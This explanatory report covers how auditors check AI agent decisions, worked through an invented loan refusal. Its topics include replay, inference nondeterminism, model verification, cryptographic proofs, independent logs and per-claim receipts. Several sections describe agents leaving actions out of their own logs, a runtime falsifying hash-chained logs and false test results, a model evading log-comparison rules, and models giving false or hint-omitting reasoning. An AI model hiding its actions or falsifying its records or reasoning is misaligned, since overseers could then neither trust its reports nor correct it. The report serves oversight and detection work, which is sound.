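*Record replay* reloads the stored record and recomputes its hashes. If they match the logged ones, the lender still has the payslip, bureau reply and letter that it logged on 14 September. Record replay doesn't rerun any part of the decision, so it would succeed even if the agent had got the arithmetic wrong.

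*Rule replay* reapplies the lender's fixed rules to the recorded inputs. For the loan, this means dividing 1,450 by 3,200 again and comparing the result with the 43% limit. Anyone who does this gets the same answer, so rule replay would expose a miscalculation or the use of an old limit. The record has to include the rounding rule as well as the limit. Debts of 1,377 would give a ratio of 43.03%, which fails unless the policy rounds ratios to one decimal place.

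In *model replay*, the software sends the recorded requests to the model again. It has to supply the recorded tool results and disconnect the real tools. Otherwise, the agent might fetch the applicant's current debts from the bureau or send the applicant a second refusal letter.

Even with identical inputs, the model may write something different. It might first summarise the file as "income of 3,200, from a January payslip", and on a second run as "income of 3,200, from a recent payslip". An officer could notice a problem with the date only from the first version. A lender should therefore have ordinary software compute the ratio and apply the limit, so that at least these steps can be repeated exactly.

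### Ten decisions re-derived from their records

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested how much an auditor can re-derive from a record alone. The Brain API system considers several ways to carry out a request, removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and picks the best. Its record lists every option, whether it passed the policy check, and which one the system chose. In all ten decisions tested, the top-ranked option that had passed was the one the system chose. An auditor could not run this check on an ordinary log containing only one proposal and a verdict.

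The test is weaker than rule replay because Chernov did not run the policies again. For the loan, the equivalent would be reading "ratio test: failed" in the record and concluding that the lender should have refused. If the system had wrongly marked an option as passing, the re-derived choice would contain the same mistake. In the one record the paper reproduces, only one of two options had passed, so there was nothing to rank.

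The result does not apply to text a model writes freely. Brain API's last step is a short rule that anyone can apply to the recorded list. A model's summary of a payslip comes from billions of calculations using the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. A decision record doesn't contain the weights, and even someone who has them may get a different summary when repeating the calculations.

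### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some deliberate randomness. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token. That should make the output repeatable, but small rounding differences can change which token scores highest.

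Computers store these scores as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it adds it to a huge number.

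This can change a word. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the score for "recent" is the sum of 1.00 and five contributions of 0.004, and the score for "January" is 1.01.

- If the computer adds the contributions to 1.00 one at a time, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00 each time. The score for "recent" stays at 1.00, so the model writes "January".
- If the computer adds the five contributions first, it gets 0.020 and then 1.02, so the model writes "recent".

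The order changes because a server processes requests from many customers together, in a *batch*. The programs that run on its graphics processors (GPUs), called *kernels*, divide up each sum differently depending on the size of the batch. The wording of the loan summary can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Given exactly the same batch, the kernels a model uses to generate text return the same result, so Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the processor's parallel parts finish in a random order.

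The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model. Its answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest soon diverged, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it.

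### The cost of repeatable output

Thinking Machines wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a model with 8 billion weights, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the kernels instead of 26.

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, now have similar modes. SGLang's version is built on these kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM's developers recommend their mode for debugging, testing and training models.

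The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text the fast way, rechecks it in groups of a fixed size, and redoes any part that differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

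Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's output by up to 74%. CoRun keeps the faster kernels but processes each prompt separately, then fills every later batch up to the same size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant method. It guarantees repeatable results only if the weights, software, hardware and division of work between GPUs stay the same, so a lender would have to preserve all of these to repeat a decision years later.

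Turning on a repeatable mode does not guarantee repeatable results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes by comparing every bit of the models' scores. Three of the four matched in every test on a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every type of test on a Gemma model. In one configuration, 103 of 296 comparisons differed when only the batch changed. Most of these differences may have been too small to change a word, but a lender should test the mode on the model it uses.

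Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, and used software to prove that its output does not depend on batching. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's. It supports only models that run on a single GPU.

### What model providers offer

A lender that rents a hosted model cannot choose its kernels. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains how to use the "seed" setting, which OpenAI introduced that year to fix the model's random choices. The setting is still in beta, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* promises a best effort, not identical output. Each response can include a "system fingerprint" that identifies the provider's configuration. If the fingerprint has changed since September, a different summary is not surprising,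 but an unchanged fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same summary. Microsoft offers a similar setting on Azure and warns that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable.

Some Claude models do not let customers set the temperature to zero. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 changes the default temperature. Requests to the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail for the same reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

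Providers also retire hosted models. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service two months later. If the loan agent had used that model on 14 September, a lawyer who requested a model replay in December would have been too late.

A lender that expects to repeat decisions should therefore consider an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and archive. Whichever model it uses, it should store the original output, because no later run can replace it. It may have to turn on logging to do this. Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, does not log requests and answers by default, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

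A different answer on the second run is not evidence of tampering. Repeating the request 100 times would be more informative. If the model recommended refusal 98 times, the original recommendation was typical. If it did so only 55 times, the applicant's result depended heavily on chance, and the lender should explain why it relied on the model.

### Checking which model ran

Replaying a decision also assumes that the record names the right model. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by secretly serving a smaller model. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that a customer cannot tell whether the provider has stored the weights at lower precision than advertised or cut an answer short. A lender could also document one model for its regulator and use a cheaper one.

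An outsider can get four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | Whom or what the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A version label signed by the provider | The provider named this model for this answer | The provider |
| A statistical check | The calculations closely match those of the named model | Whoever runs the check, and its error rate |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Approved software was running on a genuine chip | The chip's maker, and whoever protects the machine |
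| A cryptographic proof | These exact weights produced this output from this input | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

A label signed by the provider should contain the model's version and hashes of the request and the answer. It would stop the lender from naming a different model later, but it wouldn't stop the provider from lying about which model it ran. As with Figuera's receipts, signing takes under a millisecond, whatever the size of the model. But the response format that OpenAI documents has a field for the model's name and none for a signature, so an auditor has to trust the lender about the name in its log.

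In a statistical check called TOPLOC, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. A checker with the same weights then runs the text through the model and tests whether the resulting values match the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. A lawyer could not run this check on a closed model without the provider's help.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a spot check that does not require the checker to hold all the weights. The provider commits to the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and later reveals the values and weights along one path through the model. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took the provider 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying the sample took the checker 12.4 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof for the same model took 388 seconds with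 zkLLM, a 2024 system. A spot check can miss changes in any part of the calculation that the provider does not reveal.

A watermark, a detectable pattern in the text itself, is another kind of statistical evidence. Anthropic adds one to text from several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The watermark could help show that a Claude model wrote the loan summary, but if several models share it, it may not reveal which one.

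In *attestation*, a chip measures the software on a machine, usually by hashing it, and signs the result. In a scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs outlined in June 2025, a chip measures each stage as the machine starts up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the approved ones. According to noze, the two companies called this an early sketch. Attestation needs no separate proof for each answer, so its overhead comes mainly from the machine's security features slowing it down.

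NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection its H100 AI chip offers. The company under suspicion may own the machine, which would give it the access needed to attempt such an attack. Someone also has to confirm that the approved software loads the named weights, because a genuine chip can attest to a program that runs the wrong model.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

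To create a cryptographic proof, the provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. It then proves that those weights turn a given prompt into a given output. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing else about the weights, so a company could prove which closed model it ran without disclosing them.

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. zkLLM took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (December 2025) called such proofs infeasible for live conversations with models such as the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Some systems are still slow even on tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds to prove a 16-token run of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on an ordinary processor. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a 70-billion-weight Llama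 model by proving only a sample of its layers, but the result comes from a single run.

Two newer systems prove much more on a single GPU: Solberg's Sable, and Anthropic's FlashProve. The figures below come from Solberg.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens |
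| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What the proof covers | Every token of the answer, the random choices and the stopping point | By default, one token after each passage |

A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request and takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. That is too slow for a chatbot, but a loan applicant can wait a minute and a half. The proof is not strictly zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. FlashProve protects the weights, but its default proof would cover only one token of the loan summary. An optional check covers every token of a stored answer, but it applies a looser standard and cannot detect that a provider cut the answer short.

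Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. This version differs slightly from the original. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranked a different next token first at about 14% of positions. Sable's versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two common tests.

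The lender would therefore have to use the whole-number version from the start, since it could not make a decision with the ordinary model and prove it later with the whole-number one. If it also kept the request, the weights and the seed, it could wait until an applicant complained and prove only that decision.

The proof would cover only one call to the model, not whether the credit bureau really sent the figure of 1,450 in the prompt.

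### Reproducing a wrong answer

Repeatability is not evidence of accuracy. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned zero for every score would satisfy their definition of repeatable output. Basu similarly notes that if a model runs exactly as specified but states something false, the cryptographic proof will still be valid.

Similarly, the loan agent could read 3,200 from the January payslip on every run, and a proof could confirm that the named model recommended refusal each time. Neither the repeated runs nor the proof would show that the payslip was out of date.

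## Checking a claim against several records

Lenders also make claims about all their decisions at once. The invented lender might tell its regulator that "a loan officer approves every refusal", and an auditor would have to check this across thousands of applications. Zhao describes a method for such tests, using an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

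### Four things to settle first

According to Zhao, an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and so does the firm's statement about email, which Zhao therefore rewrites:

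| Element | Entry for the email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Every message with a file attached that went from the agent to someone outside the firm during March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, writes the delivery log |
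| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

A *grant* is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues for a stated action.

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. A customer who read the original statement might have expected more, so rewriting the claim is useful even before anyone opens a log.

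The firm and the auditor have to agree on all four elements before they read the records. Otherwise, the firm could find an email from 6 March that contradicts the claim, then say the claim covered only the second half of the month. Zhao adapted this requirement from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Under that standard, a practitioner considers whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained before accepting an engagement.

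The lender's claim could cover all refusals in September 2026 under version 3 of its approval policy. The auditor would need the loan agent's log, the grant log, and the delivery company's list of refusal letters.

Other common claims need different evidence:

| Claim | What would settle it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | The model, tool definitions and controls identified in each run's record match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
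| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, tested on records of every action and approval | Whether it obeyed rules that need judgement, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and hashes that match a copy held by another party, and a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers, and whether the log is really tamper-proof |
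| "Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions" | The exact version tested, with results for each data source beside a trivial baseline | Whether the result applies to a new deployment |

The baseline matters because an overall score can make a weak method look good. On a benchmark that Zhao co-wrote for spotting agents with excessive permissions, one set of rules scored 0.654 out of 1, while flagging every agent scored 0.601.

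### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The email claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every email in scope and that each one complied with the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. In all other cases, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

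A claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. One bad email contradicts the claim about March, but 999 good ones do not support it if the agent may have sent another that nobody recorded.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. If an undecidable verdict had no consequences, a firm with something to hide would do best to keep poor logs. A regulator or customer could discourage this by requiring the firm to keep specific records and treating their loss as a breach in itself.

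### Confirmations and grants

Zhao calls it a *confirmation* when someone clicks "yes" in an agent's own chat window, where the agent's software displays the question and records the answer. To approve a grant, the person instead signs in to the authorisation server, which records the approval and issues a token that the agent can present to other systems.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), says that confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires the agent's software to tie each one to a verifiable grant. One way to do this is to send a notification to the person's phone, so they can approve the action without giving the agent a password.

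Some grants involve no person, because an agent can use its own credentials to obtain permission for itself. These grants don't count under Policy P-7. An auditor who saw a valid token in the lender's log would have to check whether Weber had approved it or the loan agent had requested it for itself.

Zhao uses a later version of the draft, which an IETF working group has adopted. That version's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A firm could therefore log all these fields and still be unable to show that a person had approved sending a file to a particular address.

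### One month of email

Zhao's worked case has five states of evidence. The records are constructed for teaching, and nobody ran an agent to produce them.

| Evidence | Agent log | Grant log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | Not available | Not available | Not available | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | Contains a grant number | A user approved the same recipient and attachment | Same recipient, matching hash | Email meets P-7 |
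| C: email tx-23 | Contains a click in the chat window but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered to a press address, matching hash | Email violates P-7; March claim contradicted |
| D: email tx-31 | No grant number or shared identifier | Lost for that hour | Does not record grants | Undecidable for this email |
| E: a fourth email | No entry, although the signatures and hash chain are valid | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable for this email |

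In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. These include an approval step, but they let the agent email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer. The auditor can report that the agent's permissions are too broad, but cannot tell from the settings what it sent in March.

On 4 March, a user called Alvarez approved the grant for email tx-19 at 10:02:11, the agent sent the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later. Three separately written records agree on the recipient and the attachment. They confirm the claim for tx-19, but to support the claim about all of March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery that month in the same way.

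For tx-23, the agent's log has an entry stating that Alvarez confirmed the email in the chat window. The grant log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the email, and it contains no grant for this recipient and attachment, which is enough to contradict the March claim. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but the auditor can conclude only that the interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account. Relaxing P-7 to accept clicks would not help the firm much, because the only record of this click comes from the agent.

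The firm lost the hour of the grant log covering tx-31 while moving data to new storage. Alvarez might have approved that email too, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the missing hour as a separate finding.

In state E, the agent's signed log contains three emails, and the gateway's log contains four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent the email, the auditor could tell whether it contradicted the claim or was outside the claim's scope.

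### Starting from the other end

Financial auditors have long dealt with missing entries. *AS 1105*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, distinguishes *occurrence* (the recorded transactions took place) from *completeness* (the accounts include every transaction they should).

Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions, as the accountancy body ACCA explains. To test whether recorded sales occurred, an auditor picks entries in the ledger and looks for the orders and dispatch notes behind them. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the orders and checks that each one reached the ledger.

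The Irish regulator IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) gives the example of a company that may have understated its debts to suppliers. Testing the recorded debts "would not be relevant", and the auditor should instead look at evidence such as suppliers' statements and unpaid invoices.

In state E, an auditor who started from the agent's log would find all three emails at the gateway and might conclude that nothing was wrong. The auditor would find the fourth email only by starting from the gateway's log. Verifying the hashes in the agent's log cannot replace either test.

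### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Agents make completeness harder to test because often nobody else records their actions by default. Zhao uses one argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim.

Two versions of March could produce the same log. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is true in the first version and false in the second. An auditor who reads only this log can't tell which version happened, so the only safe answer is "undecidable", rather than "supported" or "contradicted".

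**Coverage.** To justify "supported", the auditor needs evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, such as a log that the agent does not write. Without it, the agent could send a bad email, *c*, and leave it out, and the records would be the same as if the claim were true. If the gateway's log covers every external email, *c* appears there, so the records for March differ depending on whether the agent sent it.

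Verifying authorisation requires an independent record that a person approved the action with the arguments that matter, here the recipient and the attachment. If only the agent recorded the approval, it could have written the same entry without anyone clicking. If the server recorded the approval but not the recipient, its log would look the same whether the person had approved sending the file to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper.

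**Integrity does not guarantee completeness.** A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. If the agent never logs *c*, it links the entry for *b* directly to the entry for *a*, and every hash is still correct. Signing the entries would not reveal the omission, and anchoring would only preserve the incomplete log. Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on a four-level scale, from no protection to signed entries, but a log at the highest level could still lack *c*.

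Numbering the entries helps only if whoever assigns the numbers sees every event. An agent that numbers its own entries can leave out *c* and give *c*'s number to the next email. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Each witness numbers the events that pass it, so if number 57 follows number 55, an entry is missing. This method can't detect a missing action that passed no witness, because the action was never numbered.

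Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers record accurately, that whoever signed in as Alvarez was Alvarez, and that the agent and its team may hide actions but never invent them. A firm has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself, but an intruder who controls the agent might do so. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the agent can send email without using the gateway, the gateway's log may be accurate and still omit the email that matters.

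The records in Zhao's case are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but not of the firm, whose identity team exports the grant log and whose IT department exports the gateway's log. Comparing the records can expose a faulty agent or one dishonest team, but not a firm whose departments cooperate in a fraud. When a company gives its auditor electronic data that it received from outside, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test either whether the company modified the data or whether its controls over the data work. An auditor should be at least as careful with logs that the firm wrote. Receipts signed by the recipient's mail service would be better evidence, if the service issued them.

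### An experiment with a second log

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's runtime falsify its own hash-chained log in 28 runs. The runtime left out a model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with one kept outside the runtime exposed every falsification.

The outside recorder captured all messages to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Software then compared this record with the runtime's own log. It treated entries missing from the runtime's log as omissions, and entries found only in that log as inventions or alterations.

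In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before they collected 84 new records, then altered copies of 66 of them. The software caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals, although it found real gaps in some of them.

Those gaps came from SWE-agent, a widely used program that accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model's reply contained several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, although no one had tried to hide them.

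Careful reading was much less effective. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, panels of three human readers recognised 37% as altered and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Of three AI models that read the same records, one caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals, which would give any auditor too many false alarms. The other two caught 49%.

The comparison software also has weaknesses. When the researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to evade them, 35 of 100 attempts succeeded, all by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but flagged two of 21 genuine records from another program. The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has shown that the same rules would work on a year of loan decisions.

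### What the method leaves out

Zhao sets aside three parts of a professional audit: materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence.

*Materiality* means that an auditor can disregard errors too small to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Zhao's rule has no such allowance. Because the claim covers "every" email, one unapproved email among 10,000 contradicts it, just as 5,000 would, but a customer would want to know which had happened. A firm could instead claim that a person approved at least 99.5% of the emails, and the auditor would then need a rule that counts violations.

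Sampling lets an auditor test some items and draw a conclusion about the rest. If 60 randomly chosen emails all had valid grants, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the emails lacked one, but this would not support a claim about every email. The PCAOB recognises that auditors may test all items when software can do it effectively. Matching grants to deliveries is a good candidate for full testing, provided the logs share identifiers. Sampling would be more useful for questions that require a person to read the file, such as whether the reason in a refusal letter was accurate.

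The verdict also doesn't depend on who issues it. If the firm's own staff conducted the audit, readers should know that before relying on the word "supported".

Zhao has not yet tested the method, but suggests doing so by planting known violations in complete records and then deleting some fields or entries. Researchers could then measure how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable", and how long each check takes.

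### When no independent system saw the action

The most practical objection is that many actions don't pass through any independent system. An agent may read a local file or change a database that only its operator controls. If the auditor needs an independent record of every action, they will be unable to confirm or refute most claims about such work, and operators may see little point in commissioning an audit.

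The auditor can still show that the lender's claim is false if the loan agent's own log records that it refused an application and a complete grant log contains no approval. The auditor doesn't need an independent record of the refusal, as long as the agent's entry is authentic and nobody invented it.

The auditor might also be able to support a narrower claim, such as "A person approved every attachment that passed through the gateway." That claim doesn't cover other routes, so the report should state this limit where readers will see it. The operator could then close the other routes. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 new runs to a network whose only exit was the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded.

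Other companies may have kept relevant records for their own purposes. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every one matched their outside log exactly. An operator cannot rewrite the provider's copies, so they are good evidence of what the model received and returned, but weaker evidence of what the agent did. In another experiment, the runtime sent the model a false report that a failed software test had passed, and the log of model traffic recorded that false result. The researchers detected it in all 11 affected runs, but only because they had also logged whether the test process succeeded.

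If all the logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to tell from the agents' output which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues embed statistical patterns in text as several agents write it, and can later attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. They say the method can't show whether an agent obeyed a policy.

A refusal to provide information also counts as evidence in a financial audit, according to IAASA. If the lender could get its provider's copies of the model calls but declined to, the auditor should say so. If there is no alternative evidence, the auditor may have to report that the scope of the audit was limited.

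For the invented lender, such a report might say that valid grants from loan officers covered all 412 refusal letters that the delivery company handled in September. It would also say that the claim about "every refusal" was undecidable, because the agent could also send text messages and nobody outside the lender had a record of them.

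## What an intact record shows about the reasoning

Valid grants for all 412 refusal letters would show that loan officers approved them, but not that any of the refusals was right. Checking hashes and signatures can't establish whether the reasons for a refusal were good, so the applicant's lawyer has to examine those reasons directly.

### Four properties of a decision record

Brandes separates four properties of a record that are easy to confuse. Here they are with the invented refusal, recorded in answer to his ten questions:

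| Property | What it means | What can check it | The invented refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conformance* | The record has the required parts, none of its answers is empty, and its parts agree | Software | Passes |
| *Adequacy* | The answers are specific enough for a reader to explain, limit, re-derive and challenge the decision | A reader | Passes, because it gives the figures, the rule and the payslip's date |
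| *Fidelity* | What the record says about the decision is true | Evidence from outside the record | Passes, because the payslip did show 3,200 and Weber did approve |
| *Merits* | The decision was right | Someone who understands the rule and can find out the facts | Fails |

Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it is both adequate and faithful. A sufficient record can describe a bad decision.

Software can fully check only conformance, meaning whether a record has the required form. A program that reads only the records cannot tell a true one from a false one with the same form. Brandes demonstrated this with an invented dispute over a label in a dataset. In the true record, one of three people and a computer model had disagreed with the label that the reviewer chose. He changed the record to say that both had agreed and that the decision was unanimous. The false version passed all his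 checks, and its answers were specific enough to use. Only the labelling platform's own log would have exposed the change.

If the loan record falsely said that Weber had phoned the employer to confirm the income, the lawyer would likewise need a statement from the employer or the phone records to disprove it.

Brandes also invented an example of a truthful record of a wrong decision. The rule was to flag any change to a clinical trial's main outcome made after enrolment began, but the system flagged a change made before the study started. The record included both dates and the fact that the system had not compared them. It too passed every check. A reader who applied the rule to the dates would find the mistake, and a program written for that one rule could also have found it.

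The loan record resembles this second case. Every hash, signature and approval verifies, but the refusal is wrong. A reader can see that the policy requires proof of current income and that the payslip was more than seven months old, so Weber should have asked for a newer one. The reader still can't conclude that the lender should have granted the loan, because the record doesn't include the true income of 3,600.

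The record would fail on fidelity too if it said that the applicant *earns* 3,200, and not only that the payslip shows it.

### Tying each claim to its source

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a receipt for each claim an agent makes. An ordinary log might contain the payslip, its hash and a full trace of the run, all valid, without showing which line of the payslip supports which sentence of the refusal letter. Someone could then attach a genuine citation from one applicant's file to a claim about another applicant.

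The receipt prevents this by covering the claim, its source and the run with a single hash. In simplified form:

D = H(run || claim || position || sources || versions)

Here *run* is a hash of every event up to the answer, and *position* is the claim's exact place in the answer. *Sources* identifies the supporting passages, with their text and hashes, and *versions* records which edition of each document the agent had and whether the agent was allowed to read it. Moving a claim to another run, or a citation to another claim, changes D.

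Hu and colleagues tried 1,280 such substitutions, and the receipts caught 1,275 of them. The receipts caught 99% of claims moved from one answer to another. Storing citations and traces separately caught only 18% of these moved claims, and adding a shared run number raised that to 23%.

In another test, the researchers damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, for example by changing a quotation or reordering events. The software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. When the researchers then gave each of the 16 receipts a claim that shared many words with its source but was not supported by it, the software accepted all 16.

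Those claims passed because the software accepted a claim as supported if at least half of its distinct words appeared in the cited passage. If the bureau replies "The bureau reports monthly debts of 1,450" and the agent writes "The bureau reports monthly debts of 1,540", six of the seven words match, so the false figure passes.

The researchers also tested better checks on 384 pairs of claims and passages. Two people judged each pair independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Half of the claims were unsupported.

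| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted in a test with new kinds of error | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 93.8% | 99.0% | Not tested | 0.04 ms |
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 88.5% | 34.9% | 0.06 ms |
| Word overlap with conflict rules | 7.3% | 85.4% | 9.4% | 0.23 ms |
| Model trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 14.6% | 87.0% | 15.6% | 6.84 ms |
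| General language model as judge | 12.0% | 88.5% | 12.5% | 730 ms |

The first row matters most to anyone buying a product that issues receipts. A valid receipt on its own is almost no evidence that the source supports the claim.

The conflict rules require every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and they reject pairs of opposites such as "before" and "after". They would catch the 1,540. Surprisingly, these simple rules let through fewer unsupported claims than a language model did. The test probably favoured them, since its errors included wrong numbers, swapped names, wrong dates and contradictions.

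False alarms would be more common in practice than the table suggests. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 claims are unsupported. At the rates in the table, the conflict rules would miss about four of those and wrongly reject about 139 of the 950 sound claims, and someone would have to read all of those 139.

The claim that the applicant's monthly income is 3,200 would pass the conflict rules because the number is on the payslip and the claim contains no date to compare. Recording document versions wouldn't help either. In a separate test with changing documents, Hu and colleagues' system rejected 99.5% of outdated ones, but the January payslip, though old, was still the current version because the lender had no newer one on file.

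Like the other receipts that an operator's own software creates, these are only as honest as the software that records the run.

### How often written reasoning omits what mattered

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. If the lender had logged it, an investigator might read "the payslip is from January, but nothing says how recent it must be" and learn how the mistake arose. That would be valuable if the text were *faithful*, meaning it showed what actually drove the answer.

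To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to follow the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

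*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted mentions in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model whose weights are public:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An operator that kept only the answers would therefore lose most mentions of the hint. These models left the hint out of their reasoning in only about 12% of cases, compared with 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the study used a keyword search, so a mention counted even if the model didn't admit that the hint had influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) also reports wide variation between model families, so a lender cannot assume that a rate measured on one model applies to the one it uses.

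*Lie to Me* also found that every model family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This makes the influence of social pressure harder for an investigator to detect. For example, a note in the loan file that read "the branch manager expects a refusal" could influence the agent, but the agent would be less likely to mention it.

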